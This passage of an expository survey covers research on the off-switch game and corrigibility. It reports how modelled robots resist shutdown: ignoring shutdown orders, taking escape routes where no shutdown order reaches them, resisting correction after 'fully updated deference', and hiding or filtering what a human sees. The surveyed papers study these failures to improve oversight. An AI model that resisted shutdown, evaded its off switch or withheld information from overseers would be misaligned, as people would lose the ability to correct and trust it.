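Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. The best possible robot never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human is rational. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for her. An error-prone owner eventually gains more from such a robot, but she has to wait longer. If she ordered her favorite only 60% of the time, an obedient robot would earn 0.6 a morning, but a learning robot would also get much less information from each order.

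All this assumes that the robot has the right model of its owner. If she prefers tea whenever she has a cold, but the robot's model doesn't account for colds, it will treat her order for tea as another slip and bring coffee. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot usually chose among ten actions with ten features. A robot whose model left out some of the features its owner cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

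How the robot infers the human's preferences also matters. The best robot in theory combines her orders with its prior. A *maximum likelihood* robot ignores the prior and picks whatever preferences would make her orders most probable. Milli and colleagues show that if any robot that infers preferences from orders would follow the human's first order, the maximum likelihood robot will too. It also behaves the same when its value of β is wrong. If it thinks she is twice as error-prone as she is, it will estimate all her preferences to be twice as strong, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A wrong β can change what the theoretically best robot does, because β affects how it weighs her orders against its prior.

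Milli and colleagues use this to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been the only order it had ever received. A maximum likelihood robot should almost always agree with the order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something, and in that case the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

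They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience in the meantime. This partly answers Neth, since a maximum likelihood robot doesn't depend on having the right prior. But it still depends on its owner's mistakes being noise, and on her being more likely to order what she wants than what she doesn't.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

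The robot can't check that assumption just by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the person's biases. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. So even a robot that knew what Alice would do in every possible situation couldn't deduce what she wants from that alone.

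Suppose Alice always accepts quiet hotels and refuses noisy ones. She may like quiet and choose well, or she may love noise and always choose the worst option. She may also have no preference and refuse noisy hotels by reflex. These explanations predict the same bookings, so observing more bookings won't help us tell which is right.

People usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by Occam's razor, which favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. By this standard, the Alice who loves noise is about as simple as the Alice who likes quiet, since a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. The Alice who acts by reflex is among the simplest, because the program only has to describe her behavior.

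A realistic account of a person is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this only informally. It has to include, for example, how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their measure also depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. But the problem of the minus signs remains in any language that can express them briefly.

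They conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a sensible choice. The robot can't get these from observation. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The robot would still need these assumptions if it asked Alice about her own mistakes, because people's accounts of their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

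In the off-switch game, the function π is such an assumption. A designer who makes π rise with *U*<sub>a</sub> rules out an Alice who always chooses the worst option. Under the opposite assumption, the robot would treat each refusal as a recommendation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't despair over this, and hope that a few modest assumptions will let a robot infer the rest.

### Learning from thirty noisy answers

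*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows how much a robot can learn once it has such an assumption. The human compares pairs of options and says which she prefers. Before each choice, random noise changes how good each option seems to her, so she is most likely to choose wrongly when the two are close in value. The robot estimates her utilities from her answers. If it then defers to her, the same kind of noise affects her decision.

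The paper criticizes Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimizes her own utility. The objection matters little for a single yes-or-no decision, where the only possible mistake is choosing the worse option. It matters more for a robot that learns from many answers. Someone who picks the worse option 10% of the time is as likely to be wrong about a large difference as a small one, which affects what the robot can infer from her answers.

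The researchers ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they generated a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons based on it, then calculated what the robot would do under four methods of estimating the human's utilities. One method kept only the best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does. The other three also tracked how uncertain the estimate was, some more accurately than others.

The robot with a single estimate never deferred, as Corollary 1 implies for a point belief and a fallible human. More usefully, the other three methods led to similar decisions, even though one uses a fairly crude approximation. If this holds outside the simulations, a designer could get most of the benefit of uncertainty without calculating it exactly.

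These robots had an easier task than real ones would, since they knew how noisy the human's answers were and had the correct prior. The researchers acknowledge that real applications are unlikely to have a prior that both sides know. They also prove that when the human's limitation is that she can't tell close options apart, she does best by answering honestly, because the robot's only goal is to give her what she wants. The model therefore leaves out the strategic answers that worry Neth.

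In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a sequel to their earlier paper, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe how a robot can mistake a reasonable person for an unreliable one. Alice may be unable to rank a hotel near her meeting against one near her sister, because each is better in a way that matters to her. If she has to choose, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will count at least one of these choices as a mistake, and will have less reason to defer to her next time.

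Developers often collect data this way when they train language models, by asking people to pick the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare the options and giving the robot a model in which a person can have several utility functions at once.

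## What happens when the robot's beliefs are wrong, or become certain?

If the robot's beliefs leave out the truth, Alice's refusal can't correct them. Suppose the robot thinks the hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from 5 to 15 to Alice, when it is really worth −20. The robot is unsure how much she will like the hotel, but it has ruled out that she will dislike it. Suppose also that she answers wrongly 2% of the time and the robot knows this. It calculates that booking at once is worth 10 and deferring to her is worth 9.8, so it books, and Alice loses 20.

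If Alice notices and shouts at the robot to stop, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that she would refuse a hotel of that value, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Every value below 5 started with a probability of 0, so it stays at 0, and the robot can only conclude that Alice has made one of her mistakes. Its estimate stays at 10, even after ten more refusals. If the robot thought she was more often wrong about mediocre hotels than about good ones, her refusals would push the estimate down towards 5, but never below it.

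A small doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the robot assigns a 2% probability to the hotel being worth −20 and spreads the other 98% over the range from 5 to 15. Booking now has an expected value of 9.4 and deferring has one of about 9.6, so the robot asks Alice. If she refuses, a bad hotel and a mistaken answer are equally likely explanations. The robot's estimate of the hotel's value drops to −5, and it would rather be off than make the booking.

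Ruling out the truth is one kind of *misspecification*, an error in the model the robot was given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named the effects of misspecification as a topic for future work in their original paper, and a critic addressed them within a year.

### Carey's wrong sign

That critic was Ryan Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) starts from Milli and colleagues' model of obedience, in which a human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. Carey adds a shutdown order and the possibility of a programming error.

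The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to her. A working robot learns from her orders which it is. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever she orders. Like the robot that has ruled out a bad hotel, it is sure there is a gain and uncertain only about its size.

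The fault does harm when θ is 1, which gives a 5% chance of losing 50, or an average loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Carey then tries a series of remedies. The risky action takes two steps, the human can order a shutdown between them, and being off is worth 0.

| Remedy | What the faulty robot does | Can the human gain on average? |
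|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the risky action against orders | No |
| A shutdown order that the robot weighs for itself | Ignores the order, since it expects at least 2 from going on | No |
| Programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order | Stops when ordered | Yes |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the robot can take a route on which no shutdown order reaches it | Takes that route | No |
| Hard-coded obedience, an escape route, and a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the fault | No, she gets 0 |
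| Hard-coded obedience, payment for the reward lost by stopping, and an escape route that loses the robot 0.01 | Stays off the escape route and stops when ordered | Yes |
| Hard-coded obedience, payment for the reward lost by stopping, and an escape route that gains the robot 0.01 | Takes the escape route | No |

With hard-coded obedience and no escape route, the human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot goes on regardless. A working robot earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, for an average of 0.9. The escape route removes this protection. The faulty robot thinks that a shutdown order could only be a slip, and that she makes fewer than one slip in a hundred orders, but it loses nothing by avoiding even that small chance, as in the coffee argument with *c* at 0.

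The last two remedies use a simple form of utility indifference, which compensates a robot for the utility it loses by stopping. Carey calculates the compensation once the robot has reached the stage where an order can stop it, so the robot can still prefer to avoid reaching that stage. Whether the human gains or loses then depends on a hundredth of a point of utility. Carey thinks a small gain from escaping is as realistic as a small loss, because the robot might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

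Basing the reward on what the robot could get by escaping makes the robot exactly indifferent, so the theory often doesn't determine what it will do. If the human settles every tie, the robot has to wait for her decision whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and so loses most of its autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

These scenarios show what a fault can do, and the 10% is an assumption, not an estimate. If only 1% of robots had the wrong sign, the expected loss would fall to 0.25 and the human would gain on average even without an off switch. Carey's more general argument for taking faults seriously is that no computer can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers will rely on shortcuts. Those shortcuts would have to be free of bugs and suit every situation in which the robot's values might turn out wrong. An incorrect prior could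 do the same damage as the incorrect sign.

### One small part that has to work

Carey argues that an off switch is for emergencies in which every other assurance has failed, including the assurance that the robot's model is right. The theorems about deferring apply if the robot's designers have made no errors, but an error may cause the switch to fail in such an emergency.

This is a fair objection to relying on the off-switch game as the last safeguard, but the game's result is still useful. When a robot has a sound model but doesn't know what Alice wants, her veto corrects it. The veto can't be relied on to fix errors in the model the robot uses to interpret it, though.

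Carey also shows how the safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether it could have predicted them, can miss a fault. Suppose Alice orders decaf every morning, but the robot's model has only one item called "coffee". The robot correctly predicts "coffee" every day, so it passes the test. It then starts deciding for itself and brings her ordinary coffee. In Carey's version, the robot could confuse shutting down with carrying on.

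Carey's alternative is to make the switch depend on as little as possible. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else the robot was doing. Programmers could check its code rigorously, which nobody could do for a prior over all human values. The rest of the robot would have to meet two further conditions, even if its prior, its reward function or its list of actions were wrong:

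- it has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- it has some small incentive to keep the module.

The escape routes explain why the override is not enough without these conditions. They are also the hard part, because a robot with an unknown fault could have almost any incentive. Carey thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible, but doesn't describe one. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Carey's work, concludes that, in practice, a robot that learns its utility function still needs other lines of defense. In 2026, Clark still listed the objection as a limit on what the off-switch game had established.

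### A robot that expects to learn

Learning also reduces a robot's uncertainty, and can bring it close to the coffee robot's point belief. If the robot that started with the range of −40 to 60 watches Alice for a year and learns that she values this kind of hotel between 20 and 40, its incentive to defer falls from 8 to 0, or below 0 if she sometimes makes mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, regards this as a basic obstacle to making robots corrigible through uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out his argument that if the robot can foresee that it will learn, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned.

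In the example, an AI thinks one of three utility functions is right and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is good according to all three. The AI believes that people know which is right, or at least act as if they do. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the right function must be the second or the third.

Suppose, for example, that the AI could score 1 on any of the functions by pursuing only that one, that effort spent on a wrong function is wasted, and that people would score 0.7 on the right one without the AI.

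| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the first function | 0 |
| Switch to the second | 0.5 |
| Switch to the third | 0.5 |
| Divide its efforts between the second and third | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | 1 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down willingly, even though it is better than people at pursuing any given goal. Its makers could reasonably tell it that they know something it doesn't. If the last row is included, the AI does better by staying on and finding out what they know. If it would fall back on dividing its efforts after failing to find out, staying on is the better choice whenever its chance of finding out is above 40%.

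Arbital describes problems with trying to block the last policy by making the AI believe that observation won't show it which function is right. The AI defers only because it thinks people's behavior depends on the right function, and if their behavior does depend on it, the AI can learn by watching them. If their behavior were equally good by every remaining function, the AI would learn nothing from it, but could then probably find something even better by every function and do that instead. And if no observation could show which function is right, the AI would act on the average of the functions, which is a fixed goal like any other.

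The AI would also resist changes to its uncertainty. If its programmers noticed that it was going to learn the wrong thing and tried to change how it learns, it would have much the same reason to resist as the coffee robot would have to resist a new goal.

The programmers would like an AI that believes its own reasoning will go wrong, even after it has taken that belief into account. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a man in Damascus that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Theorists disagree about how the man should reason, and Arbital offers the puzzle only as a possible direction for research.

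### Does a robot that has learned the right thing need a switch?

One reply is that a robot that has learned what people really want doesn't need to defer. The self-driving car that hides its switch from a toddler is such a robot, and few people would want it to behave otherwise. According to Arbital, this is partly right. If anyone knew how to write a starting belief that reliably led to the right values, they could let the AI learn as fast as possible, and most of the reason for wanting a switch would disappear. Yudkowsky worries that, because nobody knows how, the AI will finish learning with the wrong values and defend them.

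*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the problem and includes comments from Russell and Yudkowsky. (CHAI is Russell's research center at Berkeley.) Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its makers move to switch it off, warning that it may use the wrong color if it goes ahead now. The AI asks their favorite color, learns that it is red, and kills everyone to make red paperclips. It was uncertain about the color and deferred to people on it, but no answer they could give would have made it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

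Russell objected that an AI could end up like this only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colors. An AI with a broad prior would narrow it gradually, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on its best guess, and it can predict in advance when it will reach that point.

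They also disagreed about the robot staying on to learn. Russell treats this as one more action the robot could propose. If the robot isn't sure people would allow it to sit and watch, perhaps because it is blocking the train tracks, it should ask. He sees no problem if watching is guaranteed to be harmless.

This works for the rational human in the off-switch game, who refuses a proposal only when it is bad for her. But the people in the table press the button even though the AI calculates that shutting down leads to 0.7 and staying on leads to 1. The AI treats the press as good evidence about its current goal, but as a mistake about whether it should stay on. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI being able to separate these two questions, while Russell's depends on people being right about both.

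The most important premise concerns the values the AI has when it finishes learning. Its resistance is a disaster only if those values are far from the ones people hold. Russell's reply succeeds only if the AI's prior includes the true values, or something close to them, and the AI interprets people's behavior correctly. Alexander declines to judge between two experts, but he also thinks the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds, and otherwise Russell's does.

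Russell argued that an AI whose final values gave people 99.9% of the best possible outcome would probably still leave them far better off than they could be without it. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule that anyone can state today would end up so far from human values that it would destroy everything people care about. Neither proved his case in the exchange. Russell's figure measures the error by its effect on the outcome, but a small error in what programmers write can have a large effect. In Carey's example, the programmers got one character wrong, which turned a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

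The hotel example shows why Alice can't rely on the robot to tell her which of them is right. One robot has correctly learned that she values the hotel at between 20 and 40. Another believes the value is between 5 and 15 when it is really −20. Each expects to gain nothing by asking, and each would dismiss her refusal as a mistake. So fully updated deference is largely a problem of misspecification, as Russell's complaint about the three-color prior suggests. But it also shows that uncertainty gives no lasting protection against a bad prior, and that the robot may resist well before it has finished learning.

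In the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant who works with this kind of uncertainty calls the problem not very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about a utility function matters only while there is more to learn about the function.

Yudkowsky also objects that developers, who shape modern AI systems by rewarding good results, don't know how to make such a system pursue a goal like "whatever people turn out to want". This objection doesn't depend on what the robot ends up learning. Russell answered that the difficulty is specific to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that programmers can specify directly.

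### The price of an answer

Even a robot with accurate beliefs and plenty to learn may not ask Alice, because asking uses up her time. It would ask only if the value of that time were no more than the incentive to defer, Δ, which is 8 points with the range of −40 to 60 and 0.5 points with the range of −10 to 90.

Suppose each question loses Alice 1 point and the robot has a hundred bookings of the second kind to make. About ten will be bad, at an average loss of 5 points each, so asking about all hundred would lose her 100 points and save her about 50. She is better off if the robot never asks, even though she will then get about ten bad hotels.

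That holds only if the robot's beliefs are right. A penalty for asking removes the protection that a perfect Alice gives against a bad prior, just as her mistakes do. The robot from the earlier example believes that the range is −10 to 90 when it is really −90 to 10, so it won't give up 1 point to ask. Alice loses 40 points on an average booking. If the robot had asked, she would have lost an average of half a point, including the penalty.

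*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* analyses a robot that learns from a set of comparisons sent by the human, who incurs a penalty for each message. The penalties for earlier messages are the same whatever the robot does next, so only the penalty for the extra message needed to answer a deferral affects its choice. If the human is rational, an uncertain robot defers when it expects to gain at least as much from deferring as that message's penalty. A robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because deferring would otherwise be exactly as good as acting, and even the smallest penalty makes it worse.

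According to the paper, a human who values the off switch shouldn't penalize messages to the robot. Designers can avoid adding a penalty of their own, but questions still take up people's time, and a robot that gives no weight to that time will waste it.

### Somewhere else to look

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U*<sub>a</sub> only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

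Suppose Alice answers wrongly 10% of the time, and the robot could find out exactly what the hotel is worth to her by reading her diary. With the range of −40 to 60, deferring to her is worth 15.4. Disabling the switch, reading the diary and booking only if the hotel is good is worth 18. If Alice made no mistakes, both plans would be worth 18. So for a single decision, no other source of information can beat a perfect human, but the diary can match her, and the robot would do better with the diary if asking her reduced the value by 1. Disabling the switch and reading the diary is the last policy in Yudkowsky's example, applied to one hotel booking.

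Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave found a related problem in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (2022), where the other source of information is the human herself, later in the game. Their game runs for many rounds, and the robot can choose whether to obey an order to switch off. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. If there were only one round, the robot would gain nothing by staying on. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and then propose the other action, which could earn as much as 99.

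Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", for when she knows that the robot has something better to offer. An order to switch off then means that nothing the robot could do is worth having, so it has no reason to disobey. But this works only if she chooses the right answer. If she sometimes says "off" when she should have said "wait", there is still some chance that the other action is a good one, and a robot that loses nothing by asking about it will stay on to ask.

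She is more likely to make a mistake when the robot proposes a long plan with many branches. Freedman and Gleave suggest that she could approve only plans made of small steps, with a question before each one. But this multiplies the burden of asking by the number of steps. In their example, a household robot checks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe, but nobody would keep it. Small steps can also be hard to judge, since a person approving a computer program one character at a time would have little idea what it was going to do.

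Freedman and Gleave conclude that corrigibility in these games is very sensitive to the assumptions, but they find the failures somewhat reassuring. Their disobedient robots mostly pause, wait for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just refused. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how much of it is enough. Their reassurance depends on the robots having a sound model of the human's preferences, since Carey's faulty robot takes the refused action whenever it can.

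## What happens when the robot knows things the human does not?

A robot that knows things the human doesn't can sometimes serve her better by acting without asking, even if she is perfectly rational and the robot wants only what she wants. In the original off-switch game she knows *U*<sub>a</sub>, so nothing the robot has seen could improve her decision. But a robot that has just read ten thousand lines of code for her probably knows something about the code that she doesn't.

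*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, adapts the game to such cases. It was presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. In this version, the situation is random, and the human and the robot each see part of it. The game then runs as before, with a shared payoff that depends on the situation and on whether the action goes ahead. Both players know the rules and the probabilities.

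The researchers look for the best pair of plans, one for each player. A plan specifies a choice for everything that player might see.

### The File Deletion Game

The human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the robot knows which. Modern code crashes a computer running 1.0, while legacy code has little effect on one running 2.0.

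| Version (the human sees this) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

These are the payoffs if the code runs. If it doesn't, the payoff is 0.

If the robot always asks before running code, a human with version 1.0 doesn't know whether the code is legacy or modern. She expects the average of 3 and −5, which is −1, and refuses. With version 2.0 she expects the average of −1 and 5, which is 2, and agrees. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she knows any question is about modern code, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0.

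| Situation (each has a 1 in 4 chance) | Robot always asks | Robot asks only about modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy code | 0 | 3 |
| 1.0, modern code | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, legacy code | −1 | −1 |
| 2.0, modern code | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 |

Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of plans reaches 7/4. The second plan is at least as good as the first in every row. Acting on legacy code is therefore always at least as good as deferring here, whereas in the original game deferring to a rational human was always at least as good as acting.

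The human makes no errors of reasoning, but her answers about legacy code are always wrong. She blocks it on 1.0, where it works, and allows it on 2.0, where it fails. For a robot with legacy code, deferring is therefore worth −1/2 and running the code is worth 1, so the incentive to defer is −3/2. With modern code, deferring is worth 5/2 and running it is worth 0, so the incentive is 5/2. On each version, she has to give the same answer for both kinds of code, and the answers that are right for modern code are wrong for legacy code.

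### When one side knows everything the other does

The robot's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing useful to what the human has seen. Garber and colleagues prove that when they are redundant, there is a best pair of plans in which the robot always defers. If the human's observations add nothing useful to the robot's, there is a best pair in which the robot never defers.

The first result generalizes Theorem 1, because the robot in the original game has no information that the human lacks. The human doesn't need to know everything, or even what the robot has seen. If she reads a gauge directly and the robot sees it through a blurry camera, the robot can leave the decision to her, even if the gauge is faulty.

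In the File Deletion Game, changing who knows what can take every decision away from the human without lowering her average payoff. If she could also see which code the robot had, the robot could ask her every time, and the code would run only where it worked, for an average payoff of 2. If instead the robot could also see her version number, it could reach the same average without ever asking.

### A better-informed human may hear fewer questions

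Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of plans, since the players can always ignore it. But informing the human does not always make the robot defer to her more. Garber and colleagues show this in a second file-deletion example, with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
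| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. Running code on a version starting with 1 is worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses, but she agrees on 2.0. The robot does best by asking about both types, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running type A without asking would add the 1 and the −2 in the first column to the sum, which would lower it.

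Suppose the human can now see the full version number. If the robot still asks about everything, she refuses on 1.0, where the average payoff is −2, and agrees on 1.1, where it is 1/2. The overall payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. Her new rule is ideal for type B, because it blocks the loss of 5 on 1.0 and allows the gain of 3 on 1.1. For type A it is wrong on both versions, because it blocks a gain on 1.0 and allows a loss on 1.1.

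The loss of 2 now happens whether or not the robot asks, so the robot does better by running type A without asking, which gains the 1 that the human would have blocked. That brings the payoff to 8/6, or 4/3. The human knows more than before and gets a better result, but the robot consults her about only one type of code instead of two.

Garber and colleagues explain such cases by looking at the set of situations in which the action goes ahead. New information makes new sets possible. Here the best new set contains every situation except the loss of 5, and the players can reach it only if the robot asks less often. In other games, the robot has to ask more often for the players to reach the best new set.

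Keeping the robot ignorant can also make it ask the human less often. In another of their examples, a robot offers to fix the bugs in a program. It can see the bugs but doesn't know whether the programmer is a novice, who always benefits from the fix, or an expert, who benefits only if there are many bugs. If the robot can tell few, some and many bugs apart, it asks before fixing them unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it asks only when there are few.

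### A question can be a warning

When the robot asks about some things and not others, a human who knows its plan can learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion Game, she can tell that any question is about modern code. This doesn't change her answers, but in other games such a clue changes her decision.

Suppose the human and the robot each see a number, equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. If she knew only her own number, she would always agree, since acting is worth 1/2 on average. The robot does best by acting at once if it sees a 1 and asking if it sees a 2. She can then infer from a question that the robot saw a 2, which she couldn't do if it always asked, so she agrees if her number is 1 and refuses if it is 2. The average payoff is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if she ignores this clue.

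*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the human misses the warning. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is giving way, but its operator can't see this. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so by her estimate the grab is worth 49 on average.

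If she treats a question from the robot as routine, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking has a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change anything, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack comes down. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it. The robot in this model isn't sure that she would mind a collapse, and gives that only a 50% chance, but the shared understanding is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. (Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. One that could switch itself off might have done so.)

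Tong recommends designing the interface so that people can rely on a question as a warning, or so that questions are rare enough to be informative. Over many rounds, the operator could also learn from accidents to be suspicious.

### Sending a few words first

The bypass in the File Deletion Game depends on the robot being unable to say which code it has. Garber and colleagues then let each side send the other a message, without penalty, before the robot chooses. If the robot has enough different messages to report everything it has seen, it can always defer. For the files, the two messages "legacy" and "modern" are enough. If the human can report everything she has seen, the robot never needs to defer.

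Letting the robot send more messages never lowers the best possible payoff, but it can make the robot defer less when there are too few messages to report everything. Suppose the robot may face any of three cases. If it can't tell the human which one it faces, it does best to ask her every time. With two messages, it can identify the two cases where her judgment matters most, and it may do better to handle the third itself, because asking about that one too would make a message ambiguous. If the third case is by far the most common, the robot now hardly ever asks. With three messages, it can go back to always asking.

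Garber and colleagues' printed example of this ends in a tie, because a robot that always asks can do just as well with two messages. Slightly reducing two of the losses in the third case breaks the tie, so their conclusion stands.

Restricting what the human can say may also reduce deference. In one example, a human who can send one of two messages gets a perfect result from a robot that consults her in some situations of each of three kinds. Without the messages, the robot consults her about only one kind and switches itself off in the cases it no longer asks about. Deferring less therefore means consulting the human less often, which can result from excessive caution as well as from the robot taking control.

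### A human who ignores the clue

All these results assume that the human works out what the robot's choice reveals. Real people may not, and finding the best pair of plans is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. Garber and colleagues therefore consider a human who decides only on what she has seen, as if she had learned nothing from the robot's question. The robot knows this and plans accordingly.

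The three-version and bug-fixing examples have the same results, because the human was already making the choices she would have made without the clue. So the surprising results don't depend on clever coordination. But informing her can now lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of computer and two equally likely programs, and only the robot knows which program it has.

| Computer | Program A | Program B |
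|---|---|---|
| First kind | +1 | +1 |
| Second kind | +2 | −3 |
| Third kind | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she has the third kind, she refuses on that one and agrees on the others, because their average is 1/4. The robot asks if it has program A and switches itself off if it has program B, for a payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can tell all three apart, she also refuses on the second kind, because its average is −1/2. The robot can no longer get the gain of 2, and the payoff falls to 1/3. If she had taken the question as a sign of program A, she would have agreed, and the payoff would have stayed at 1/2.

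A robot that could choose what this human sees would therefore have a reason to show her less.

### Robots that hide things to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines when a robot that shares the human's goals would *interfere* with her observations. Interference means giving her a less informative view when the robot could have given her a fuller one with otherwise identical effects. The paper finds three reasons for a robot to do so.

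A robot may hide information from a human to pass on what it knows. If it can't talk to her, it might remove incompatible versions of some software from the list she is choosing from. The deletion by itself destroys information, but if she knows the robot's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of plans for the human and the robot that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the robot's whole policy. The robot also has no need to hide individual entries if it can tell her what it knows, or if it knows nothing that she doesn't.

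A robot may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what she wants. If her choices among the real options wouldn't reveal a preference the robot needs to know, it could disguise one of the options and watch what she picks. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

The last reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she makes more mistakes with the manual when only 1 is at stake, and she earns about 3.86 on average. With the summary, she always expects 4 to be at stake and earns about 3.93. The gain is tiny and depends on this model of her mistakes.

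In simulations where a person picked one of five products, the more private information the robot had, the more it gained by hiding options. When the person chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding all but one product, leaving her no choice. When she chose more sensibly, hiding too many products wasted what she knew.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. They conclude that not all interference is bad, and suggest that assistants could tell users when they are hiding something and let users override that choice. Users would need this kind of help because a robot that was steering them could produce the same shortened list as a helpful one.

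### Is bypassing the human a safety failure or good service?

Judged by the payoffs in the File Deletion Game, the robot serves the human well by running legacy code without asking her. The payoffs are her own, and she never does worse this way than when the robot asks first. She also knows the robot's plan and has the best reply to it. Given a choice between the two plans in advance, she would have picked the one with fewer questions, much as an employer tells an assistant which matters to handle alone.

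As in the original game, running a harmless script unasked and disabling an off switch count as the same move. The file example supports the first much better than the second, because the robot would ask every time if it had a way to say "legacy".

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the result as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. Garber and colleagues argue that the best plans in their game may not be desirable, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants. For example, she may not want anything to run on her computer without her permission, even if the results would be better. The researchers don't claim that their examples are typical, and they leave open how often such cases arise.

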